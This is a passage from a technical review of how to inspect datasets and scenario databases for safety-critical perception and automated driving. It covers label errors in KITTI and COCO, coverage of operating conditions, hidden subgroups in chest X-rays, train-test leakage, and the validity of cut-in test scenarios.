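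On the same test set without inserted errors, AutoVDC flagged 71 labels, and people confirmed 39 of them as real mistakes, a precision of 55%. Most of these mistakes were boxes around completely hidden objects. Nobody searched the rest of the set, so the detection rate on real errors is unknown.

In another test, the researchers let AutoVDC delete every label it flagged. It removed 696 of 758 inserted errors, but also 46 correct labels. The researchers note that the correct labels it removes are often rare or ambiguous cases, which a safety engineer would least want to lose. They recommend that people verify the flagged labels. They also acknowledge that the first stage will miss errors that annotators make consistently, because the detector learns them as correct.

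### Labelling four datasets again

Penquitt and colleagues chose two datasets of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two of everyday scenes, COCO and Pascal VOC. Members of the team had earlier corrected the labels of one class in part of KITTI, in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025). For the new study, they divided the work into three stages with simple tasks.

First, three annotators in turn put a point on every object in an image that might belong to a given class. Each saw the earlier points and added any that were missing. They also marked doubtful objects, as instructed. Next, one annotator drew a tight box around the object at each point, and a second checked or corrected it. In the third stage, at least 11 people decided what each box contained, which took 17 to 21 seconds of work per object in total. They could also answer "can't solve", and doubtful objects went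 to further annotators, for a total of up to 33 votes. The team kept the votes as a "soft label". If nine of eleven people choose "car" and two choose "van", the label is 82% car and 18% van. The final dataset contains the objects for which one class received more than half the votes.

The annotators saw a proposed class before they voted, and this influenced some of them. For kitchen objects in COCO, the proposed class received 90% of the votes on average, compared with 73% when another group saw the same objects without a proposal. The proposal made no such difference on KITTI. The team corrected the votes statistically where it found a bias, and experts removed duplicate boxes.

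To see how complete the labels were, experts then looked for every visible object in 600 images of each dataset, or 500 for Cityscapes.

| Dataset | Original labels | New labels | Visible objects without an original label | Visible objects without a new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 18.6% | 9.3% |
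| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 11.1% | 3.8% |

This careful process gave a better reference than the original labels, but it still missed about one visible object in nine on KITTI. It also lost some objects that the first annotators had found. The new KITTI labels had no counterpart for 849 original boxes, and a manual review accepted 594 of these as valid. Class labels did not improve measurably. From samples, the authors estimate that about 3.4% of the original KITTI labels and 3.5% of the new ones have a clearly wrong class, with a margin of error of more than two percentage points.

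### Why KITTI lacks 57.4% or 2.4% of its labels

The study counts a label as missing if a new box overlaps no original box with an IoU above 0.1. Its loose criterion includes objects of any size if at least half the votes agree on the class. By this count, KITTI is missing 22,710 labels, equal to 57.4% of the number it originally had. The strict criterion includes only objects at least 40 pixels high with at least 80% agreement, which reduces the count to 961, or 2.4% of the original number.

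Object size explains most of the gap. Of the 22,710 missing objects, only 1,179 are at least 40 pixels high, and requiring more agreement lowers that number to 961.

KITTI's "don't care" regions also inflate the loose count. The original annotators marked these regions and deliberately labelled nothing inside them, while the new annotators labelled the whole image. About 16,000 of the missing labels are in these regions. Outside them, the loose criterion gives 6,650 missing labels (16.8%) and the strict one 397 (1.0%).

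The right figure depends on what the labels were supposed to contain. An unlabelled pedestrian in a "don't care" region is an error if the dataset is required to have a box around every visible pedestrian, but not if the requirement excludes those regions and training and testing ignore them too. KITTI has no explicit labelling policy, so Penquitt and colleagues had to write their own after studying the existing labels. COCO presents a similar problem because its original annotators often drew one box around a crowd where the new annotators labelled each person.

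The authors conclude that missing labels are the main kind of error in all four datasets, but this holds only under the loose criterion. Under the strict one, badly placed boxes outnumber missing ones on KITTI (2,174 to 961), COCO and Pascal VOC. The authors note that some of these may really be missing labels that happen to overlap a neighbour's box. Still, a team that cares mainly about large, unmistakable objects should look for badly placed boxes as well as missing ones.

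### The ranking methods on real errors

Penquitt and colleagues could measure both precision and detection rate by using the new labels as a reference. For each method, they used the ranking cut-off that best balanced the two.

| Ranking on KITTI | Precision (loose) | Detection rate (loose) | Precision (strict) | Detection rate (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, review every unmatched detection | 1.8% | almost 100% | 0.2% | 100% |
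| Detector confidence | 56.6% | 62.3% | 20.4% | 48.8% |
| Training loss | 21.3% | 24.8% | 4.8% | 14.5% |
| ObjectLab | 41.0% | 33.5% | 23.4% | 27.7% |
| MetaDetect | 51.2% | 15.9% | 35.6% | 47.6% |

Under the loose criterion, plain detector confidence beat all three specialised methods on KITTI and the other datasets, but it missed more than a third of KITTI's errors, and more than four in ten of the items it flagged were false alarms. Under the strict criterion, MetaDetect did best on KITTI, with nearly the same detection rate as confidence and far fewer false alarms. A team inspecting its own data would probably get somewhat worse results than the table shows, because it cannot choose the best cut-off without already knowing the errors.

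The researchers did not test all the methods under the same conditions. The training-loss method needs a two-stage detector, so it used Cascade R-CNN, while the others used Grounding DINO, which takes class names as text. ObjectLab rates whole images, so the researchers combined its ratings with detector confidence to rank single boxes. When they ran every method on Cascade R-CNN, confidence ranking on KITTI fell to 28.2% precision and a 30.5% detection rate, only slightly ahead of the rest, and ObjectLab did best on COCO. The choice of detector thus mattered at least as much as the ranking formula. One likely reason is that the researchers had trained Cascade R-CNN on KITTI's labels, which omit some objects, but not Grounding DINO.

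These results are much weaker than the earlier ones on inserted errors. Schubert and colleagues deleted, moved, reclassified or invented labels at random, in equal numbers. A randomly deleted label usually belongs to an object that an annotator could see well enough to label, and a detector tends to find it easily. Real annotators leave out small, hidden and crowded objects, which detectors also miss. A detector can also learn a consistent omission, such as distant cars never being labeled, but not random deletions. The researchers had also limited their driving images to clear weather in daytime to make sure the original labels were good.

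The method was also tested on real errors by reviewing 200 flagged items per dataset. Its precision was up to 71.5% on public datasets and 97% on a company's images of car parts. Reviewing only flagged items does not show how many errors the method missed.

Precision also depends on the number of inserted errors. In AutoVDC's test, about 300 of every 1,000 labels were wrong. The system found 276 of them and wrongly flagged about 18 of the 700 correct ones, so its precision was 94%. If only 20 in 1,000 labels were wrong and the system found errors and flagged correct labels at the same rates, it would find 18 errors and wrongly flag about 25 labels, and its precision would be a little over 40%. The 55% that Vasa and colleagues measured on KITTI's real errors is closer to this figure than to 94%.

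*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to recognize label errors from artificial examples, in which labels have been dropped, flipped or invented. If real errors look different, the method could work less well and its test results could be distorted.

### Unsafe detectors or a changed yardstick

Wrong test labels also change detectors' scores. Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on both sets of labels by average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nearly all the scores fell by a few points on COCO and Pascal VOC, and they rose by a few on Cityscapes. The detectors' ranking stayed largely the same on these three datasets. On KITTI, RT-DETR-L fell from 78.5 to 27.3, and the two other detectors that the team had trained on KITTI's labels fell almost as far. Grounding DINO, which the team had not trained on those labels, rose from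 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook all three.

The detector's scores on the old labels were nearly three times its scores on the new ones, but the retraining experiment suggests that much of this gap comes from the change in labelling convention. When the researchers trained RT-DETR-L on the new KITTI labels, it gained 34.1 points on the new test labels and lost 44.0 on the old ones. The detector reproduces whichever convention it has learned and scores badly under the other. The researchers say that an independent comparison would need a third set of labels or another task.

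Small objects and "don't care" regions may not account for the whole drop, because RT-DETR-L's score for large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4. Grounding DINO's score for large objects rose from 36.2 to 67.5, so the two sets of labels must also differ for large objects. Different class definitions may partly explain this. For example, the number of seated people went from 222 to 1,030, and average precision gives this rare class the same weight as cars.

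Neither score shows whether a car with this detector would hit anyone. Average precision gives a parked car at 80 metres the same weight as a child at 15 metres, and it doesn't measure whether the detector misses the child in one frame or in twenty. The study does show that a good score on the original labels is no evidence of how well the detector finds objects missing from those labels. If such an object is outside the "don't care" regions, a test on those labels may even count a correct detection of it as a false alarm.

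### Which errors matter on the road

The strict criterion selects errors that are easy to agree on, but these are not always the dangerous ones. In a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels, a person 1.75 metres tall appears 720 × 1.75 / d pixels high at a distance of d metres. The person appears 40 pixels high at 31.5 metres and only 27 at 46 metres, which is roughly the distance a car at 80 km/h needs to stop. A review limited to objects at least 40 pixels high would skip this person beyond 31.5 metres, although the car must start braking at about 46 metres.

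Kang and colleagues' tool, Fixy, lets users rank missing labels partly by danger. Users can include an object's distance from the vehicle in the score, so that nearby omissions rank higher. Kang and colleagues consider moving vehicles the most important to detect. They counted the errors Fixy found, but did not test whether correcting the nearest ones first makes a detector safer.

Distance alone is also a crude measure of danger. It ranks a parked car 10 metres away in another lane as more dangerous than a child 25 metres ahead who is walking towards the road. Estimating collision risk requires paths and speeds, which a single photograph does not contain. Fixy's tracks contain positions over time, so a team could compute how soon each unlabelled object would cross the vehicle's path and review the most urgent cases first.

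An error's effect also depends on the dataset and on how often the error recurs. Schubert and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors lost little performance when a certain number of training labels were missing, while another study, on dental X-rays, found a marked loss from boxes of the wrong size. In a test set with only five motorcycles near the vehicle, failing to label one removes a fifth of the evidence on nearby motorcycles. If annotators miss nearly every partly hidden motorcycle, a ranking based on a detector trained on their labels will probably not reveal the missing labels.

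Reviewers can find such habits by checking a large enough random sample that no program has ranked. Penquitt and colleagues had an expert check the classes of 200 original KITTI labels. The expert found 5 that were certainly wrong, from which they estimate an error rate between 1.1% and 5.7%. Such a sample might not include any partly hidden motorcycles, so a team that worries about them has to draw a separate sample of images in which they are likely to appear.

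## Checking for missing conditions, misleading patterns and overlap between datasets

To find missing conditions, an inspector needs a list of the conditions the dataset should cover, taken from the operational design domain (ODD). Ranking labels by how suspicious they look cannot reveal that a dataset has no images of fog, because there is no label to rank. For a pedestrian detector, the list might have eight attributes, including weather, light and type of road, with four values each. The values for weather could be clear, rain, snow and fog. The inspector tags every image with its values, counts the images for each value and for combinations of values, and compares the counts with the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

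### Counting combinations

Eight attributes with four values each give 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations, far more than most teams could collect. Inspectors can instead check only that every pair of values from two different attributes appears in the dataset. There are 28 ways to choose two attributes out of eight, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 448 pairs. Each image contains 28 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images could cover all 448.

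Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, counted the pairs of tags that appear together in a dataset for a component that marks the railway track in images taken from trains and trams. They found 712 of 714 pairs, a coverage of 99.7%. But one image is enough to cover a pair, as they point out, so the figure doesn't show whether the dataset has enough images of each pair for a model to learn it or for a test to measure the model's error rate on it. A dataset that covers every pair can also lack some triples, such as children, dusk and rain together.

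For properties that vary continuously, an inspector can compare ranges. In *Does the dataset meet your expectations?*, Parthasarathy and Johansson (2020) ask engineers to write down the expected range of each property, then compute an overlap index between that range and the dataset's. The index is the length covered by only one of the two ranges, divided by the total length covered by either. It is 0 when the ranges are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If objects should have a brightness between 100 and 255, but those in the dataset lie between 200 and 255, the index is 100 / 155, or about 0.65. Like the count of pairs, the index doesn't reflect how many examples there are, so adding a few dark images could lower it a lot.

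The two researchers also tried to find gaps in a dataset without tags. They simulated images across the whole expected range and gave them to a classifier trained on the dataset, assuming it would be less certain about unfamiliar images. The best classifiers gave a familiar image a higher certainty than an unfamiliar one in about 85% of comparisons. The images were hand-drawn circles and squares, so the result may not hold for street scenes.

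### Rare conditions and repeated frames

A team that collects images without targeting particular conditions can estimate its chance of missing a rare condition. If a condition occurs in a share p of images, n independent images all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a condition that occurs once in 100,000 images, a dataset of 100,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no example. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 300,000 images, and even then the team may have only one or two examples.

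The formula assumes that the images are independent, but consecutive video frames are not. Suppose the 100,000 images come from 1,000 recordings of 100 frames each, and a flooded road appears either in every frame of a recording or in none. If one recording in 100,000 shows a flooded road, the chance that the dataset contains none is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, the same as if each recording had only one frame.

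The number of frames in a driving dataset can overstate its variety. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja and colleagues (2023) divided the ground covered by two widely used datasets into 60-metre squares. Argoverse 2 has nearly four times as many samples as nuScenes but covers only 1.7 times as many squares. Both consist of about 1,000 drives, with ten labelled samples per second in Argoverse 2 and two in nuScenes. An inspector should therefore count drives, places and encounters as well as images.

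### Tagging the data by machine

A person or a program also has to assign the tags. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SCOUT* that a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to tag one short driving scene. Their list contains 68 types of conflict between road users, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. Tagging their 90,000 scenes by hand would take at least 15,000 hours.

The team, from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, automated the work. It first trained a vision-language model on 8,000 scenes that already had tags and used it to tag 80,000 more. It then trained a small model, SCOUT, to reproduce those tags from features that the vehicle's software already computes. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the vision-language model. On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.80, compared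 with 0.84 for the vision-language model. SCOUT did worst on turning vehicles, where it missed 28% of the conflicts.

These scores measure agreement with another program more than with people, because a mostly automated tool produced the reference tags that the paper treats as human labels. The paper also reports results for four broad groups of conflicts, which can conceal poor results on a rare type. False tags can easily make a rare type look well covered. If nine of 90,000 scenes show a certain conflict and the tagger wrongly reports it in 0.1% of the others, the count rises from 9 to about 99. A person should look at the counted scenes before an inspector accepts that a rare condition is covered.

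### Tests of the checks

*Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an ontology can expose gaps in training data that harm a detector. An ontology is a list of concepts and the relations between them, for example that a fire engine is a kind of fire vehicle and has a ladder. The team built one ontology for emergency vehicles from public knowledge bases and another for image quality, with entries for blur, contrast, illumination, occlusion and resolution. A program could then use the labels to count how many images showed each entry.

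The researchers made three training sets of 504 images each, one with everything on the list, one without tow trucks and one without fog. The queries revealed both gaps. The detector trained on the full set recognised 15 of 16 tow trucks, while the one trained without tow trucks recognised none. This was almost inevitable, because a detector cannot report a class missing from its training labels. On 15 foggy images, the detector trained on the full set gave 10 correct answers and the one trained without fog gave 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the full set had only 20 foggy images.

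The researchers planted both gaps, so the experiment doesn't show how many unknown gaps the method would find. They also assumed that all six vehicle categories should be equally common instead of measuring how often each occurs on the road. The categories in the full set were not quite equal, with 103 images of ambulances and similar vehicles but 84 of tow trucks, because some images showed several vehicles.

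EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on a larger trial in aviation, the two-year MLEAP project by Airbus Protect, the French testing institute LNE and the software company Numalis. One of the project's three tasks was to find methods for judging whether data are complete and representative. The partners identified more than 15 factors that influence these two properties, reviewed over 80 references and put the applicable methods into a selection grid. They tried the methods on small, simple datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on data for aviation tasks such as detecting dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft.

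None of the methods could isolate the effect of even a few of those factors. Most were designed for other purposes, and experts had to interpret the results carefully. The experiments gave usable information about tables and images but not about speech. The project recommends relying on the ODD to determine what data to collect and on the trained model's behaviour to find where the data need more work.

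Simple counts can still expose gaps in such data. Another of the project's aviation tasks was to transcribe air traffic controllers' instructions, including those spoken with French and Chinese accents. At a conference about the project, EASA (2024) listed five collections of recordings. Only Airbus's own collection, which has 150 hours, includes Chinese accents. The other four have about 34 hours in all. A count of hours does not show whether 150 hours are enough, or whether the recordings contain enough background noise and fast speech.

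EASA also pointed to a tension between representativeness and diversity. If one drive in 1,000 takes place in fog, a representative dataset of 10,000 drives has only 10 foggy ones, too few to measure an error rate well. A team may collect 500 foggy drives instead. If the detector does worse in fog, the average over this enriched dataset overstates the error rate on the road, so the team has to weight each condition by how often it occurs. Errors in fog then barely affect the average, so the team should also report each condition separately.

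### Conditions that nobody listed

The main weakness of all these counts is that they cover only the conditions someone thought to list. In the railway study, the test images had tags for sunny, rainy and cloudy weather but none for fog, so the coverage of 99.7% did not take fog into account. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the average overlap between predicted and labelled areas fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. Their other case study tested a component for recognising stop signs, and its tags did not include snow. The component missed 3.3% of the signs in the original images and 32.6% after the researchers added artificial snow.

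These drops show that a nearly perfect coverage figure can leave out a condition in which the component performs much worse. They do not prove that missing training data caused the errors, since fog and snow also make objects harder to see. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to retrain the components with foggy and snowy images and test them again.

Drawing the list from large knowledge bases helps only partly. Vonderhaar and colleagues found detailed categories of emergency vehicles in one, but it had no entries for image quality, and they compiled that part from academic papers. Their finished list still lacked rain, snow and reflections, which they named as useful additions.

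Some methods try to avoid the list by examining the trained model. Sahu and Carlan used a tool that records which combinations of neurons respond to the test images. They then generated images to produce the missing combinations, and the stop-sign component missed 98.3% of the signs in them. This figure is hard to interpret because an image made to activate certain neurons may not resemble anything a camera would record. Someone still has to judge whether such an image could occur in the ODD.

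The objection therefore limits what a coverage figure can show, but counting still takes little effort and can find shortages of known conditions, provided that the inspector publishes the list of conditions with the percentage. To find unknown conditions, the team needs data chosen without the list, such as recordings from a new city or a random sample of the component's errors. It should add whatever it discovers to the list.

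### Cues that accompany the right answer

A dataset with plenty of images of every condition can still teach a model the wrong cue. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) found that most chest X-rays labelled as pneumothorax in its dataset showed a drain. The model performed far worse than its overall score suggested on patients without drains, who had not yet received this treatment and were at much greater risk.

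In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 800 have drains and 200 do not. If the model finds 95% of the patients with drains but only half of those without, its overall detection rate is 86%, which conceals the problem. For a hospital using the model to find untreated cases, the relevant rate would be 50%.

An inspector who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue, such as a chest drain, can label the images for it and compare the model's results on patients with and without a pneumothorax, each with and without a drain. A model that relies on drains will miss pneumothoraxes in patients without drains and raise false alarms for patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. If a pedestrian detector's training images mostly show people on zebra crossings, the inspector can make the same comparison by testing it on people away from crossings and on empty crossings.

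Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list further reasons a model may perform poorly on a subgroup, including rarity, subtle visual signs and less accurate labels. They also stress that some hidden subgroups matter more than others. For example, they considered their results on degenerative disease unlikely to matter clinically, because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

Comparisons between subgroups can also mislead. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that an apparent gap between demographic groups may come from differences in their mix of cases. To rule this out, the study samples the same combinations of finding and label for every group. It also repeats its main test on images in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax, because the labels in an older public dataset came from written reports.

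Misleading cues that nobody suspects are harder to find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes two common approaches. One compares error rates across recorded attributes, so it cannot find a cause that was not recorded. The other groups images by the features the model has computed and looks for groups with many errors. The paper argues that training encourages a model to discard irrelevant variations, such as small differences in how a machine takes the picture. If such a difference causes the errors but is missing from the features, the second approach will not find it either. The paper instead proposes spectral analysis, which describes an image by its coarse and fine structure.

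### Near-identical images in training and test data

Leakage can consist of exact copies, near copies or different pictures of the same place. Inspectors often look for exact and near copies with a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that describes an image's rough visual pattern. Similar images have hashes that differ in only a few bits, so a program can quickly compare millions of pairs and flag those with small differences.

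*AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection* (2026) reports that removing training images that resembled test images cut the training set from 8,561 images to 2,922. The images were frames taken every four to ten seconds from videos recorded by a robot in sewer pipes. The robot sometimes moved very little between frames, so nearly identical images could end up in both training and test data.

*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately created leakage. They carefully split a set of driving images, then copied test images into the training data in steps, starting with 179 images, a tenth of the test set. They also computed the hash difference between every training image and every test image, roughly seven million pairs with a 70–30 split. Copied images are the easiest leaks to detect with a hash. Neighbouring video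 frames, the more likely leak in driving data, differ slightly, so detecting them depends on how large a hash difference the inspector still counts as a match.

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) looks for leakage by searching the training set for matches to each test image. It represents each image as a list of numbers that changes little when the image is cropped or resized, then uses two thresholds to separate hard leakage from soft leakage. People still have to check the results. In *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023), a hash wrongly flagged some pairs of aerial images because it ignores small structural differences.

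### Places that occur in both sets

Two drives through the same crossroads in different months may produce no similar images, because the light, traffic and lane differ. A perceptual hash will probably not flag them, although the kerbs and buildings are the same. The inspector has to compare the recorded positions to find such overlap.

Lilja and colleagues found that 85.5% of the test samples in nuScenes and 41.9% of those in Argoverse 2 lie within 5 metres of a training sample. Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *StreamMapNet*, compared areas instead and found that 85% of the validation area in nuScenes and 54% in Argoverse 2 also appears in the training data. The datasets' designers had separated the drives in time, which is adequate for detecting cars because the same car is rarely in the same spot later. Separation in time is not enough for online mapping, in which a model draws the lanes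 and kerbs around the vehicle from its sensor data, because the model can recognise a building and reproduce the map it learned there.

Lilja and colleagues redrew the sets so that training and test places were separate. When they retrained and retested the mapping methods, some lost more than 45 points of mean average precision on a scale of 100. Some design choices that had seemed to help made less difference.

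*AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), a later mapping system that combines aerial images with the car's own sensors, shows a similar gap within one test. When it mapped an area of 100 by 50 metres, it scored 90.1 at places inside the training area and 39.3 outside. The gap was modest for a smaller area of 60 by 30 metres. The aerial image of a place is the same in training and testing, so this system can benefit more from repeated places than one that uses only the car's cameras.

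*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examines whether testing models in places that appear in their training data also inflates driving scores. In NAVSIMv1, a benchmark in which a model plans a path from recorded sensor data, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The researchers made a geographically separate split that lowered this share to 0.2%, trained each model once on each split, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither version's training data. The old split's training data, however, might have included other drives through the same places.

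| Model | Change in score, each version on its own test set | Change in score, both versions on the same scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | −2.1 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | −0.3 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | +2.3 | −1.5 |

The first column understates the effect because the new test set is easier. Ego-MLP, which uses only the vehicle's own motion and so cannot recognise a place, scored higher on it. On the same scenes, the three models with sensors lost more than twice as much as Ego-MLP. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where a training drive from the old split had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the old split also drew roads that no camera could see.

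Poh and colleagues discuss a contrary result by Löwens and colleagues, who removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and found no drop on a benchmark that includes artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the removal with two other models on recorded scenes, both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so recognising places cannot explain the whole drop. The two studies used different models and scenes, and neither establishes whether the advantage of training on Pittsburgh remains when its scenes are re-rendered.

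Memorising a place is not always a fault in a model. If a shuttle's ODD consists of a few streets, a test on those streets is relevant, but it should include streets that have changed since the training drives. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a dataset in which some test scenes are at least 50 metres from the training scenes and others show roads that changed after they were mapped.

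## Checking scenario definitions and scenario databases

An image dataset can lack foggy scenes or show the same street too often. A scenario can also misrepresent how traffic moves or set the wrong pass criteria for the tested car, so an inspector has to check what each scenario describes as well as count the scenarios.

### From words to exact values

Engineers usually start with a functional scenario, a description in words such as "another car cuts in ahead of the tested car on a motorway". They then define a logical scenario by choosing ranges, such as a gap of 10 to 80 metres and a speed of 20 to 35 metres per second for the other car. A program picks exact values from these ranges to create a concrete scenario. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the abstract scenario, which uses constraints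 instead of ranges. One of its examples requires the tested car to be slower than the other car for ten seconds and at least as fast for the next ten.

A whole type of event can go missing while scenarios are still written descriptions. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) describes a language model that writes new scenarios modelled on crash records. The researchers instructed it not to write rear-end or head-on collisions, and the events they told it to avoid included an oncoming car turning left across the tested car's path. These exclusions may suit their purpose, but another team could mistake the scenarios for a representative sample of real crashes and conclude that such turns are rare.

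Parameter ranges can be too narrow because teams often take them from recordings, which reflect local conditions. *scenario.center* (Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, 2024) compared four urban junctions and found fewer close encounters at the one with a speed limit of 30 km/h than at the others, where the limit was 50 km/h. Tests based only on ranges from that junction would be too easy for the other three.

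A program that draws each scenario parameter independently can produce unrealistic combinations. For example, a gap of 10 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second may each occur in traffic, but rarely together. Schuldes and colleagues therefore use a sampling method that accounts for how the parameters depend on each other.

The pass criterion can be wrong in two ways, which *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls false acceptance and false rejection. In false acceptance, the car passes a test that never created the intended danger. For example, if the tested car drives more slowly than planned, the other car may cut in 80 metres ahead of it instead of 20, and the tested car passes because there is no collision. The criterion should therefore also require that the cut-in happened at the intended distance. In false rejection, the car fails a test that no car could have passed.

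A program that extracts scenarios from recordings can also make errors, such as missing a cut-in or mistaking a jump in a vehicle's measured position for one. Even a correctly extracted scenario can become unrealistic when replayed, because the recorded drivers were reacting to a different car. If the tested car brakes where the original driver did not, the replayed car behind will run into it. Schuldes and colleagues also offer a replay in which a driver model takes over the other vehicles when such a conflict arises.

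### A cut-in that leaves five metres

The tested car is driving at 30 metres per second when another car enters its lane 10 metres ahead at a constant 20 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 10 metres every second, so a reaction time of 0.5 seconds uses up 5 metres. The tested car must then remove the speed difference of 10 metres per second within the remaining 5 metres. This takes braking of v² / (2d), or 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m/s², slightly more than the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary tyres usually give.

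Unless the car can swerve into a free lane, it will hit the car cutting in even if its learned component detects the cut-in at once. A collision in this scenario is therefore weak evidence about the component. A controller trained on such cases could also learn the wrong response. If it learns by trial and error in a simulator, it receives a penalty for each collision, in this case however hard it brakes. It may learn to slow down whenever there is a car in the next lane, because that is the only way to avoid the penalty.

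A different pass criterion can make the scenario useful. If the car braked at 8 m/s², the speed difference at impact would be √(10² − 2 × 8 × 5), or about 4.5 m/s, compared with 10 m/s without braking. A test that limits the speed difference at impact to 5 m/s would show whether the car reacted in time.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, automated the sorting of collisions. They trained a simulated car to provoke collisions with a self-driving controller on a two-lane motorway, and gave it a bonus only for valid ones. A collision after a cut-in is valid if the gap was at least

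d = (v₁² − v₂²) / (2a) + v₁ × t + 5 metres,

where v₁ is the speed of the tested car, v₂ the speed of the car ahead, a the braking that both can achieve (5 m/s²) and t the reaction time (0.2 seconds). In the example above, d is 50 + 6 + 5, or 61 metres, so the method would discard the collision as invalid.

The formula is strict because it assumes the car ahead may brake to a standstill. If that car enters 30 metres ahead and keeps its speed, 25 metres remain after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, and gentle braking of 2 m/s² is enough. A collision would be the tested car's fault, but the method would discard it too, because 30 metres is less than the formula's 61. A filter against unfair scenarios can therefore hide real weaknesses, so an inspector should take a sample of the discarded collisions and calculate how much braking would have prevented each one.

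Unfair collisions can make up a large share of a test set. *AuthSim* (2025) treats a collision as meaningless for testing if the other vehicle was mainly responsible. Two comparison methods each produced 290 collisions, of which 222 and 205 counted as effective, so roughly a quarter were of no use. The share also depends on what controls the car under test. In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), about 40% of the collisions were avoidable when the CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot was in control, compared with 84% for a machine-learning controller.

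But people do cut in dangerously, and a team could excuse a bad controller by calling every aggressive manoeuvre unrealistic. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) argues that a car should tolerate some misbehaviour by other road users and that the ODD should cover it. Zhang, Tao and colleagues know of no method for defining an ODD completely, so setting its boundary still takes some judgement. A team should at least set its limits for gaps and braking before it sees the test results.

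### The four quality criteria of scenario.center

The scenario.center database, built at RWTH Aachen University, turns recordings into scenarios without manual labelling. Schuldes and colleagues tried it on inD, a set of drone recordings with 13,499 trajectories from four junctions. Programs split each drive into sections and found 59,253 base scenarios, each a relation between two road users over a period, such as following or crossing. Schuldes and colleagues judge the database's quality by four criteria.

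The OMEGA format includes minimum requirements for the accuracy of the input data and for the representation of objects and their classes. All recordings are first converted into this format.

The **scenario concept**, the system of categories, must be unambiguous and complete enough to classify any traffic in the input. This is checked with a structured argument instead of a measurement. Each argument applies to a particular use, because a test of emergency braking needs different details from a test of lane changes. The completeness of the whole database can only be approximated from common uses.

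The third criterion is the **quality of processing**. The programs must work on varied recordings, and the team must repeat its checks often, especially when the input changes. In the trial, the researchers examined 150 randomly chosen base scenarios by hand and found no errors in category or timing. If 2% of the 59,253 base scenarios were wrong, a sample of 150 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with up to about 1,200 errors in the full set. The sample contained only scenarios that the programs had found, so it does not show how many they missed.

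The last criterion is **coverage** of real traffic, which depends on the amount and variety of data in the database. The researchers propose an estimate of coverage that accounts for biases in the input. The trial included four junctions, so it can cover only a small part of urban traffic in general.

### What 100% coverage of the highD recordings means

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, proposed four measures of coverage and tried them on highD, which contains more than 40,000 kilometres of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the tested car, and a program extracted about 237,000 scenarios in ten categories. The largest category, following a vehicle that cruises at a steady speed, has 102,308 scenarios, and the smallest, merging between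 two vehicles, has 819.

**Tag-based coverage** compares the scenarios with the ODD. Each scenario carries tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left". If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and n is the number a team wants for each pairing, then

coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories).

The sum runs over all pairings of a tag with a category. Because of the minimum, a surplus in one pairing cannot make up for a shortage in another. The 18 tags and 10 categories give 180 pairings, and the rarest has 12 scenarios, so coverage is 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, nine pairings fall short, and coverage calculated from the published counts is 96.6%. That average does not show that one pairing has only 12 of the desired 100 scenarios. None of the 18 tags describes weather, light or road layout, so even 100% coverage does not mean that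 the scenarios include rain or darkness.

**Time-based coverage** is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least n scenarios, with partial credit for fewer. If M(t) is the number of scenarios in progress at moment t, then

coverage = Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n × number of moments).

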